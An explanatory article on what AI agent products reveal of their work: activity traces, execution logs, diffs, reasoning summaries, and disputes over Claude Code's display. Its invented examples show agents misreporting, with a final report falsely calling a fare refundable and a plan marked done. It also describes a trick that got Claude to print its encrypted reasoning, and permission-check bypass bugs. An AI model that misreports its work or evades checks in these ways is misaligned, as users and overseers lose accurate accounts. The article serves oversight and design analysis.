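# What AI Agent Products Show Users of the Work Done for Them

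## What is an agent activity trace, and who reads it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so the model can act as well as answer. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands. Research agents search the web and write reports with references, and computer-use agents click and type in a browser. People give an agent a task, often do something else while it works, and come back to a result. A run is one piece of delegated work, from the request to the agent's last message.

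An activity trace is the display that most agent products give users of how a run went, such as a list of steps, screenshots, sources, or a plan with ticks beside it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" in the same sense, for the information a system gives its user about planned steps, actions, references and screenshots. Engineers often use the word for the complete technical record behind the display. We call that record the execution log, because it can differ greatly from the trace.

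### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before then.

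The documentation for Claude Code's underlying software, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* (as it stood on 21 September 2026), sets out the same cycle with a small example. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests the test command, and the software runs it and returns three failures. The model then asks to read two files, asks for an edit and a second test run, and receives the news that all three tests pass. Last, it writes a sentence to say so. (Anthropic counts four "turns" in this example. Bolin would count one, since he uses the word for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply.)

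In both descriptions, the model never accesses a file or web page directly but writes a request, which ordinary software acts on before returning the result. This division of labour determines which of them writes each part of the record.

### The layers of record

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of coding sessions, compares the plan an agent states, the log of what it executes and the report it gives at the end. The model writes the plan and the report, but the software records the log as the tool calls happen, so a reader can check the plan and report against a record the model did not write. A run also leaves the reasoning and the finished work, which makes five layers in all.

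The model writes the **displayed plan**. In Codex, as of January 2026, it does this by calling a tool named update_plan, so the plan also appears in the log as a tool call. The log shows only that the model sent that text. A tick beside an item means that the model marked the item as done.

The **raw reasoning**, or chain of thought, is text the model generates for itself before it answers or acts. Users often get a shortened version called a reasoning summary. In Bolin's example from Codex, a piece of reasoning comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

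The **execution log** pairs each tool call with its result. The model chooses the command or search words, but the results, such as test output or the text of a web page, come from outside the model. This makes the results more useful to anyone checking the work.

**Changed files or pages** are the work itself. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's disk, not the closing message. A diff shows which lines were added to a file and which were removed. A browser agent leaves behind a booking, a sent form or a full shopping basket, and a screenshot shows how the page looked at one moment.

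The **final report** is the agent's closing message. It is also written by the model, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it usually covers only a small share of what the agent did. In long runs, the model may write it without access to the whole history. Codex, for example, replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it grows past a threshold. Anthropic's software attaches its own data to the final text, including the cost and a status. The status distinguishes a run that finished from one that hit a limit, so a wrong answer can still be marked as a success.

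The product designer decides how much of all this appears on the screen. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers who build on its software can handle only the final result, follow progress turn by turn, or stream the text live. The loop runs the same way in each case.

### One run, shown four ways

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A traveller asks a browser agent for the cheapest refundable ticket from Leeds to London on Friday 13 November, leaving after 16:00. The booking site has a box labelled "Refundable fares only". The agent never ticks it. A full log, much abridged, might look like this:

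| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write plan | Plan stored: search trains, keep refundable fares, sort by price, check refund rules |
| 2 | Open booking site | Search form |
| 3 | Search Leeds to London, 13 November | 31 trains. Departure filter: off. Refundable fares only: off |
| 4 | Set departure filter to "after 16:00" | 12 trains. Refundable fares only: off |
| 5 | Sort by price | 18:15, Saver, £38, no refund; 19:15, Flex, £61, refundable; 10 more |
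| 6 | Open the 18:15 train | Seats available. Saver fare, £38, no refund |
| 7 | Open the train company's refund page | "Flex tickets: full refund until departure" |
| 8 | Update plan | All four items marked as done |

The mistake is easy to see in this table, where the filter is "off" in steps 3 and 4 and the words "no refund" appear in steps 5 and 6. A real log could be harder to read, with the full text of every page the agent opened and nothing to mark the words "no refund".

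Many products would fold the same run into a collapsed list:

- Planned the search
- Searched trains from Leeds to London
- Filtered and sorted results
- Checked fare details
- Checked refund policy

Nobody could find the mistake in this version, because every line is true. The agent did filter the results, but by departure time, and a reader who has refunds in mind will probably assume "filtered" covers them too. A missing action is also hard to notice in a list of the actions the agent took.

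A source list would contain two links, one to the search results and one to the train company's refund page. The list alone would not reveal the problem. To find it, a traveller would have to suspect something already, open the refund page, see that the rule applies to Flex tickets, and go back to check which kind of ticket the agent had picked.

The final report reads: "The cheapest refundable ticket is the 18:15 at £38. The train company gives a full refund until departure." It presents the error as fact, alongside a real policy that applies to a different fare. The displayed plan doesn't reveal the error either, since it has a tick beside "keep refundable fares". A screenshot taken at step 5 would reveal it if the image included the unticked box or the fare conditions.

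The traveller can also open the £38 fare and read its conditions before she pays, which doesn't require a trace.

### Three readers

The developer who builds the agent wants to repair it, so she needs to know why the box stayed empty in the train run. Perhaps the page text that the software passed to the model left out the checkbox, or perhaps the model had it and ignored it. *ExecWeave* (2026) surveys several tools that developers use to answer such questions, including LangSmith, Langfuse and W&B Weave, which record an agent's operations. Weave displays them as a tree of nested calls. Each timed step in such a record is called a "span". *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents whose builders use these records to trace an error in an answer to its origin, which may be a tool call, a model call or the choice of which agent should handle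 the request. Such logs typically come with step counts, error rates, response times and the amount of text processed, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). The traveller could not use those figures to find out whether she can get her money back.

The traveller is an end user who wants to know whether to accept the result. So is a programmer who uses a coding agent. He can read a diff and a test result far better than the traveller can, but he did not build the agent and does not plan to fix it. He wants to know whether the change is safe to keep. Skill at reading logs is separate from the reason for reading them, but the two are easy to confuse because the first users of coding agents had both the skill and the tools.

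An administrator or auditor reads the trace later to find out what happened. If the traveller's employer paid for the ticket and cannot recover the £38, they may ask who gave the instruction, what the agent had permission to buy, and what the booking site returned. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for records with this sort of reader in mind. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses three ways to get more of it. Agent identifiers let other parties recognise that they are dealing with an agent. Real-time monitoring flags bad behaviour as it occurs, without requiring a stored log. Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs of an agent to help trace the source of a harm after an incident.

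What an activity log contains depends on who keeps it. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, can see everything that goes in and out, so its log of the train run could hold all eight steps. The booking site could log only the requests that reached its own pages. Chan and colleagues also describe a trade-off in how detailed a log should be. It may hold brief summaries or every action, and the fuller version is more useful to an investigator but more expensive to keep, harder to analyse and more revealing about the user. Even a log of the train run would show where the traveller plans to be on a Friday evening. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for surveillance.

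They do mention that a log of how an agent manages its memory may help a user understand it, but the purposes they give are mostly audits, investigations, research and better monitoring. So even a good case for keeping activity logs doesn't show that the traveller could use one to check anything.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that one trace rarely serves all its readers "without translation", because their tasks differ. Developers need detailed sequences of actions and errors, while auditors need permissions, policy versions and retained decisions. Users need a clear account of the actions that had consequences and of what they can still change. The paper also includes operators, who watch for current risks, and third parties, such as a second passenger on a booking the agent has altered. Shi and DiFranzo had no data from users, but the train log supports their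 argument well enough.

### Why a trace might help, and why it might not

The reasons for showing people how a machine works predate language models. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on people who relied on automation when they should not have and people who rejected it when it would have helped. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

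Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and they recommend, among other things, showing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand. An activity trace appears to be a display of this kind. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares software agents with human agents and points out that designers can make software agents record their own activity automatically and in detail, which should give them an advantage here.

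Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). A trace of one run gives the traveller almost entirely process information. She cannot learn from it how often this agent gets refundable fares right, but it can make her trust more specific, which Lee and See also count as an improvement. If she reads "no refund" in step 5, she can stop trusting the agent about this fare while still trusting it with timetables.

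She has to read as far as step 5, though, and she may well not. Lee and See report experiments in which people who only had to monitor an automated system caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks, and whose system was highly reliable, missed many more. Experienced pilots did no better. People delegate work to an agent largely so they can do something else, so the second situation is the normal one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also observe that when an agent's communication is cumbersome, users either check less or spend longer checking than the task itself would have taken. The traveller could repeat her search with the box ticked in about a minute, and few people would read a long log to save a minute.

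A trace may also do harm by looking thorough. In Lee and See's review, concrete, well-organised detail in displays tended to raise trust, sometimes because of surface features with no obvious link to what the system could do. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. A tidy list of five sensible steps could well raise the traveller's trust in the same way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable, and they describe an "illusion of accountability".

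A trace can also come too late to prevent a mistake. If the agent had bought the ticket as well as found it, the traveller could have learned from the log how she lost £38, but she could not have used it to get the money back. Shi and DiFranzo worry about records taking the place of remedies. Of the 63 public papers and documents they examined, 37 clearly described traces for monitoring, but only 2 clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action. They picked documents that were rich in technical detail, so the counts do not measure how common either feature is in actual products, and companies may have controls that they do not publish.

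The step lists in today's agent products look much like the records developers find useful for debugging. An end user who asked for a train ticket, a research summary or a repaired program, and did not watch the agent work, needs to decide whether to accept the result. Can they tell from the trace?

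## What do coding agents show of their commands and edits?

Activity traces are most likely to help users check delegated work when that work is coding. Most users of coding agents can read code and run tests, and programmers were reviewing each other's changes line by line long before coding agents existed.

Some coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and show their steps there as they work. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows the steps in a side panel and marks the agent's edits in the files themselves. Cloud agents, such as GitHub Copilot's cloud agent and Google's Jules, work on a copy of the project on the provider's servers. Their work usually ends in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone on the project can accept or reject. Programmers can interrupt a terminal agent when a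 run is going wrong, but they often look at a cloud agent's work only after it has finished.

A public argument in February 2026 about how much a terminal should show concerned one line of text in Claude Code. It led both users and Anthropic to explain what they thought such lines were for.

### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Until January 2026, Claude Code showed the names of the files it opened. In an example from *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026), the agent reads package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md, and the screen lists each name with the number of lines read. Version 2.1.20, released late that month, replaced the list with the single line "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". It shortened the display of searches in the same way, to "Searched for 1 pattern".

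The program still shows the names briefly, while the tool call is running, but drops them when the line collapses, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch that restores them. A programmer who looks up a minute later has to press a key to see them.

Users objected on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. The patch's author cites issue 21151, which had 184 reactions at the time of writing. In February a user called Yoshi published a blog post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", and a long argument followed on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

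Many of the objectors wanted file names so they could stop a bad run early. One chief technology officer described a repository that holds the code for many parts of a business, where files containing the word "payment" may be unrelated, and said agents went to the wrong part at least once a day. This user wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds, and after that was happy to move on to another task. A second user had often noticed from the file names that Claude was missing some context, and had saved thousands of tokens by interrupting it. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies measure use, so stopping a bad run early saves money on plans that charge by the token.

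Security was another reason, since a programmer may want to know at once that an agent has opened a file of passwords. Claude Code has rules that forbid access to chosen files, but these rules can fail. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists a fix for search tools that had ignored the rules when they reached a file through a symbolic link, a pointer to a file or folder stored elsewhere. A visible file name gives the user another chance to notice such access, but not a reliable one. The same version fixed a fault that let someone swap a link after the permission check so that the agent read or wrote outside the approved location, and the file name on the screen could still have looked harmless.

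Some users also wanted to scroll back through a session and see where the agent had been. This is the only one of these uses that involves checking after the fact, since the others depend on someone watching, at least for the first few seconds.

A screen-reader user, the technology chief of an accessibility company, complained in the replies to Boris Cherny on Hacker News. Sighted programmers can skim a long output, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The user therefore had to choose between a meaningless count and far too much text. The old list of names had been a usable middle option.

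Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, asked people on GitHub to try the new display for a few days. He argued that it let them concentrate on what mattered, which he took to be diffs and the output of commands and connected tools. He explained further on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. When Claude Code came out, he wrote, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong, but by February 2026 Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. Runs that long produce far more tool calls than a terminal can comfortably display, and users had told Anthropic that the output overwhelmed them. His team had used the shorter display internally for over a month, and he reported that most users preferred it. He gave no figures for this, and at least one reader found it hard to believe.

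Cherny was right about the volume of output, since nobody is going to read several hours of file names. But the volume doesn't explain why the short version should be a count. One user asked what anyone could learn from "Read 4 files" and suggested that a spinning icon would do as well. Cherny replied that Anthropic wanted people to keep some understanding of what the model was doing, and that it might hide more as models improved, though he didn't think they had improved enough yet.

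A user could tell from a count that an agent had edited a program without reading any of it. Otherwise, the count is accurate but unhelpful, like "Filtered and sorted results" in the train example.

### Why verbose mode did not settle it

Cherny first directed the critics to verbose mode, an existing Claude Code setting. It showed file names, but also the model's thinking, the full output of subagents (additional agents that the main one launches to do part of a job) and the output of hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. People who wanted three file names complained that they got several screens of text.

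Anthropic then changed verbose mode to show the paths of files and searches, and moved the thinking, hook output and full subagent output behind Ctrl+O. This was close to what the critics had asked for, but many of them kept rejecting "verbose mode" because they thought it still worked the old way. Cherny had to explain several times that it had changed, and he agreed in the same thread that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

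One user who had liked the old arrangement found that Ctrl+O now showed details for only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required pressing Ctrl+E. Cherny said that Ctrl+O used to show everything, but that many terminals were too slow to draw so much text without flickering. He promised to raise the limit to between 10 and 20 messages. Several programmers didn't accept the explanation. They pointed out that terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades, and that a standard program, `less`, exists to page through it.

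Users disagreed about what to show. One wanted to see the model's thinking because it sometimes listed three things to look at that the model then didn't look at. Another suggested separate levels for thoughts, files, commands and subagents, as logging software has long offered. A third wanted to hide all the code and show only plans, summaries, decisions and questions. No default could have satisfied all three, which is an argument for finer settings, but Cherny had said he wanted to avoid overly specific ones.

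Sawers describes a workaround called claude-devtools, a free program that reads the session logs Claude Code stores on the user's machine and turns them back into a list of reads, searches, edits and tool calls. It also shows diffs, token use and the path each subagent took. Its author wanted the detail without the noise. The program could work only because version 2.1.20 had changed the trace but not the underlying execution log, which still contained the file names.

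### What Claude Code has shown since

After February, Anthropic made the full record easier to search, and also gave users ways to see less of it.

In the spring Anthropic added search to the transcript that Ctrl+O opens, so a user could find a command the agent had run 400 messages earlier. The company also offers a fullscreen display that draws only the visible messages, which deals with much of the slowness Cherny had described. A user's setup determines whether they start in this display or the older one.

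In early April, Anthropic (2026) introduced a focus view, which shows only the user's last prompt, one line about the tools used, and Claude's final response. The line about tools includes diffstats, which count the lines added and removed but don't show them. Users can now hide even the diffs, which Cherny had named in February as the thing to concentrate on. When the view appeared, its key in fullscreen was Ctrl+O, which had brought up more detail during the dispute. In Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the current guide to the controls, Ctrl+O opens the transcript.

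People who run several sessions at once get another summary in the agent view, which lists each session in a row. Each row used to show the raw text of a tool call. Anthropic replaced this with a coloured word for the session's state and a headline written by a classifier, a model that sorts or labels text. The headline is probably easier to read, but it gives the user a model's description of the work instead of a piece of the log. When a session is waiting on the user, the panel behind its row shows the exact request.

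Subagents are harder to follow. Claude Code runs them in the background by default so that the main conversation can continue. Version 2.1.251 let people following a session from another device through Remote Control watch a foreground subagent's tool calls and results live, but still showed them only a status for background subagents. To see a background subagent's transcript, the user has to open it from a panel or with the command /tasks.

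Until this autumn, some events in a subagent's work did not appear in the main view. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether a tool call can run without the user's approval. If this check returned no answer for a subagent's call, the main view showed nothing. According to its release notes, Anthropic (2026) added a notice for this case on 3 November. Finished subagents could also drop off the /tasks list. Three days later, Anthropic added a row for them so that users could reopen them, even after a restart.

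The following table gives the main displays in the terminal version, as Anthropic and Cherny described them between February and November 2026.

| Activity | Ordinary view | With a key, command or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Files read and searches | A count; names appear only while the call runs | Verbose mode gives paths; Ctrl+O opens the transcript |
| Shell commands | Commands and output, which Cherny wanted users to concentrate on | Search the transcript for an earlier command |
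| Commands in the background | A task the user can track; the output goes to a file | Open the task or the file |
| Edits | Diffs | Focus view reduces them to line counts |
| Background subagents | Status only, for someone following by Remote Control | Open the transcript from the subagent panel or /tasks |

The agent's thinking is mostly hidden too. Cherny said in a later thread that Anthropic hid it from the interface because most people didn't look at it.

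A user who already suspects something can look up almost everything in the right-hand column. That is an advantage over products that keep no detail, but it doesn't help a user choose which of 400 messages to open. Anthropic has tried to address this with an optional feature called "You should know". During longer tasks, a second agent periodically rereads the conversation and looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a compromise Claude made without mentioning it or a result that looks wrong. If it finds something, a short note appears above the prompt.

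The feature is off by default, and every check uses tokens. The second agent is another request to the same model and has no tools, so it can read the results already in the conversation but can't open a file that the first agent didn't open. I expect it to be more likely to notice a failed test that the first agent glossed over than a problem in code that neither agent has seen.

Other terminal agents also show a short view by default, so the count that annoyed people in February is part of a common pattern. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a design note for a coding agent, compares Qwen Code's display with Claude Code's. In both, users press Ctrl+O to see the full tool output.

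### Cloud agents and their session logs

Users of cloud agents, by contrast, see a proposed change first and can then go back to find out how the agent arrived at it.

GitHub announced Copilot's cloud agent in May 2025, under the name "coding agent". When a programmer assigned it a task, it opened a draft pull request and added its changes there as it worked. A separate session log showed its reasoning and the tools it used. OpenAI launched a cloud version of Codex in the same month. When it finished a task, it cited the terminal output and test results behind its work, so a user could trace a statement such as "all tests pass" to the lines that supported it. Jules, also from that spring, showed a plan before it changed anything and a diff afterwards. The companies have revised these products many times since, so the current versions may differ from the original designs described here.

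Codex's citations are useful for checking work afterward because users don't have to search the whole log, but they cover only what the agent mentions. If the agent never ran the full set of tests and never claimed to, no citation will show that the tests weren't run.

Session logs attached to pull requests also reach people who had no part in the run. The programmer who gave the task may remember telling the agent to leave the login code alone. A colleague who reviews the pull request has the diff, a description, and perhaps a link to a log of several hundred steps. He has a routine for reviewing diffs but probably not for reviewing logs.

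Terminal and cloud products overlap. In April 2026, Anthropic added a command, /autofix-pr, that lets a programmer hand a pull request from the terminal to the web version of Claude Code. The web agent then monitors the project's automated tests and the reviewers' comments, and adds fixes until the tests pass. The programmer may have closed her laptop by then, and when she returns, she'll see a green mark for the passing tests and a diff of the changes.

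### What a diff leaves out

A diff is in some ways the most trustworthy thing a coding agent produces. Software computes it by comparing two versions of the files, so the model can't leave an edit out by forgetting to mention it. A diff of the whole project also shows edits in the same form however the agent made them. Claude Code, for example, can change a file with its own editing tool or with a command-line program such as sed, though the release notes for v2.1.21 record an attempt to make it prefer the editing tool. A trace sorted by tool might list the sed edit as just another command.

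But it covers only the files the project tracks, and only how they differ between the start and the end. Here is an invented case. An online shop charges customers for delivery twice if they change their address at checkout, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The diff has two lines:

```
- total = total + delivery_fee(address)
+ total = subtotal + delivery_fee(address)
```

This looks right. The old line added a new fee to a total that already included one, and the new line starts again from the price of the goods. The log of the run, much abridged, has five steps:

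1. Search the project for "delivery_fee".
2. Read checkout.py and delivery.py.
3. Change the address on order 1182 in the team's shared test database, to reproduce the fault.
4. Edit checkout.py.
5. Run the delivery tests. All six pass.

The shop also has discount codes. A file called discounts.py subtracts the discount from the total before the fee is added, so the new line charges every customer with a code the full price. The agent never opened discounts.py, and nothing in the diff points to it. A reviewer could find the mistake if she remembered how discounts work, but the diff doesn't show how they work.

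A list of the files read would give her a better chance of noticing that the agent missed one. If she knows the project and sees only checkout.py and delivery.py, she may wonder why the agent didn't read the discount code, but "Read 2 files" wouldn't prompt that question. This is the strongest reason I can see for the objectors' position in February, and it applies even to someone who didn't watch the run. Cherny wanted users to concentrate on diffs and command output, but a diff can't show which files the agent didn't read. Even with the list, she might not notice that a name is missing.

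The diff doesn't show which tests the agent ran, either. If the agent had deleted a test, the diff would show the missing lines in red, but here it didn't run the discount tests, which changes no files. The command output hints at this, because "six passed" is a small number for a whole shop. Many teams have better protection because their own server runs every test on each pull request, so the result doesn't depend on which tests the agent chooses to run. This would catch the discount mistake if someone had written a test for it. At launch, GitHub's agent needed a person's approval before those automated checks would run.

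Even a full set of tests and several careful reviewers can miss a bug. Anthropic's engineers described one in Claude Code that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning as a session went on, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The change that caused it had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The bug arose from the interaction of three systems: Claude Code's handling of its context, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's extended thinking. Reviewers reading a diff see only one side of such an interaction. This is one case, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the change to an agent, so we can't infer from it how often review fails. But the reviewers worked at the company that makes the product, and most people who review an agent's changes will know less about the surrounding code than they did.

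The diff omits step 3 of the log, the changed order, because the database isn't part of the repository. For the same reason, it omits emails the agent sends, programs it installs on the machine and settings it changes in online services. The execution log will usually contain the command that performed each action. But if the command started a script, the log may contain only the script's name and output, and the reader would have to open the script to learn what else it did.

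A pull request lets the programmer accept or refuse only the changes to files. If she refuses this one, order 1182 will still have the wrong address.

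## How much of the model's reasoning can users see?

In the delivery-fee example, the log shows which two files the agent read, but not why it ignored the discount code. The agent might never have noticed discounts.py, or it might have decided that discounts had nothing to do with delivery. A reviewer could find out which by reading the model's reasoning, but with the main commercial models she gets only a summary written by another model, or nothing.

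### How a reasoning summary is made

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes what happens to Claude's reasoning. The model first works through the problem in words, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping ideas that fail. A different model then summarizes this text, but the first model never receives the summary. Anthropic's server sends the developer's software the summary and a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only Anthropic can decrypt. The software returns the signature with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. The developer decides whether to show users the summary.

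In one of the guide's examples, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists the steps of Euclid's algorithm, beginning with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. A reader can check each line by hand, so it hardly matters what the summariser left out.

An agent's reasoning contains more judgement and less arithmetic. Suppose the browser agent in the train example had reasoned like this: "She wants a refundable fare. There's a box for that, but I'll sort by price first and check refunds at the end. The refund page covers Flex tickets. This one is a Saver. Probably the same rules." An accurate summary would be "Compared fares by price and checked the refund policy." But it would leave out the only parts the traveller needed, which are that the agent put off using the refundable-fare box and guessed that Saver tickets have the same refund rules as Flex tickets.

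A summary can also look more like the model's own thinking than it is. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* includes an example summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" It is written in the first person, and most readers would take the "I" for the model itself. The summary includes the idea that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence that doesn't do this, and the summary gives no reason for the change.

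Models sometimes return no reasoning summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply relaying the company's internal position confirmed that o3 and o3-pro sometimes omitted the summary, particularly when a request included tools. Agents depend on tools, so this affected them most. The same reply mentioned an improved process for GPT-5. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese-language guide from Google, states that the summary field may be empty if the model did little reasoning, but that the encrypted signature is always present.

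### What the companies return

Developers use these models through an application programming interface (API), and each company sets rules for what its API returns. Google and OpenAI have similar policies, and Anthropic's has become stricter over time. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Its guide for those models is *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

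| Model provider and date of the documentation | Raw reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models, June 2026 | Not readable | On request |
| Google's Gemini, September 2026 | Not readable | On request |
| Anthropic's Claude, November 2026 | Not readable at any display setting | On request for newer models; by default for Opus 4.6 and older |
| gpt-oss, undated | Readable by whoever runs the model | Recommended for end users in place of the raw text |

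Customers pay for reasoning they can't read. In a sample response published by OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or about 86%, are reasoning. OpenAI and Google return a count of reasoning tokens, so developers can tell how much reasoning took place. OpenAI may also require an organisation to verify its identity before giving it access to reasoning summaries from the latest models.

Anthropic shows less of its models' thinking than it used to. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. According to AWS's *Extended thinking* in January 2026, customers could still ask their account team for Claude 4's full thinking. On Opus 4.7 and later models, Anthropic leaves out even the summary unless the developer asks for it.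 Some of the newest models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

Anthropic has since added a middle option, still in beta, that returns only the short progress updates some models write between tool calls. In the company's example, Claude reports that a retry never refreshes an expired token and says it is about to edit auth.py to fix this. A user can check the planned edit against the next tool call, but she would have to read the code to confirm the diagnosis.

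Developers can read all of gpt-oss's reasoning, but OpenAI tells them not to show the raw text to their users. The traveller therefore sees no more of the reasoning with this open model than with a closed one, unless the developer of her booking agent ignores this advice.

### Why the companies withhold it

Anthropic says it withholds Claude's full reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Reasoning is especially valuable for distillation, and Anthropic argues that copied models may gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Its *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Encrypting the reasoning was not enough to stop them, because a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.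 Anthropic now checks that the earlier messages are unchanged, for newer accounts on some models and for all accounts on others.

Some Hacker News users suspected that Anthropic cared less about the safeguards than about its competitors. One asked why the company would fear copying if, as its own research suggests, the reasoning isn't a true account of how the model works. Another replied that text can improve a model's performance without being a true account. Reasoning can therefore be worth stealing even if it gives users poor evidence of how the model works. But that doesn't settle who should bear the burden of preventing theft. Access through an account team suggests that Anthropic could show full reasoning to customers it had vetted.

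Raw reasoning may also contain material that nobody has edited for readers. OpenAI warns gpt-oss developers that the reasoning may include harmful content or repeat rules from the developer's instructions. In OpenAI's own products, a summariser model reviews the text and blocks harmful parts. There is a good case for removing instructions for making a weapon, but hiding the developer's rules is harder to defend because users may need to know them. If the booking company had told its agent to prefer certain fares, the traveller would want to know. Anthropic adds that thinking blocks can contain private information, and encryption keeps that information out of a transcript someone shares or leaks.

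For Claude Code, Cherny also gave delay as a reason, since the answer starts to appear sooner without summaries. A user then asked for the raw text, which would need no summariser and so would avoid the delay. Another replied that Anthropic would never allow this because of distillation. If so, the delay results partly from the decision to protect the raw text. Anthropic describes the time that summarising adds as minimal, and says the main benefit of omitting the thinking is not having to stream it before the answer.

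OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for using summaries. One safety argument is that a company can search raw reasoning for signs that a model intends to cheat or do harm. If customers also read that reasoning, the company has a reason to train the model to make it sound polite and sensible, which makes a bad plan less likely to appear in it. But a company could publish the reasoning without training the model to make it look good. Keeping the reasoning private also makes users rely on monitoring they can't inspect.

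### What users want it for

Several people who replied to Cherny used the reasoning to steer Claude. One stopped Claude when it was thinking in the wrong direction. Another often realized while reading that he had left an instruction out of his prompt. A third ran a program that searched his unsupervised agents' thinking for certain words and phrases and interrupted the agents when it found one. One was "pragmatic", which in his experience meant that Claude was about to choose a poor fix. Another was "pre-existing issue", which Claude used for faults it said it had not caused.

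Another user pointed out that Claude had correctly labelled some faults in his projects as pre-existing, so the program would have interrupted a true statement. Someone else had often seen Claude write confused, irrelevant thoughts and then take the right action, so stopping it early could waste good work.

The user who stopped Claude early said that he more often read the reasoning after a failure, to understand what had gone wrong before trying again. Google similarly advises developers to study the thought summaries when a response is not what they expected. This helps with checking after the fact, but only once someone has noticed a failure, and the traveller doesn't know that she has the wrong ticket. One reader objected that the code is always a better guide to what an agent is doing than its thinking. That is true of the finished change, but the code doesn't show that the agent decided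 not to open a particular file.

### The Laurenzo analysis

In March 2026, Anthropic removed thinking from Claude Code's display. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, posted an analysis on GitHub that linked the change to worse work. The analysis covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). In TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she says every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

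*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), gives the same totals and the method behind them. Claude wrote the document from benvanik's logs of four programming projects. All thinking was visible until 4 March. By 8 March the software was hiding 58% of the thinking blocks, and from 12 March it hid all of them. Over the same weeks Claude read fewer files for every edit, down from 6.6 until 12 February to 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

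Hidden text can't be measured directly, so the analysis used the signatures. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.971. The length of a signature could therefore stand in for the length of the thinking:

| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of thinking |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters |
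| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March, all thinking hidden | 600 |

Nearly all of the fall came before Anthropic hid any of the text, and the estimate was slightly higher afterwards. These figures do not support the idea that hiding the text made Claude think less.

Cherny answered that the change affected only the display. He also suggested that when Claude analysed the logs, it might have taken the missing text to mean that no thinking had happened. That objection is largely unconvincing, because the signatures don't depend on visible text. He named two other changes. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude began to set the length of its own thinking, and on 3 March the default effort setting dropped to medium. The first change fits the table well, because the period of long thinking ends the day before. The second came too late to explain the drop in February.

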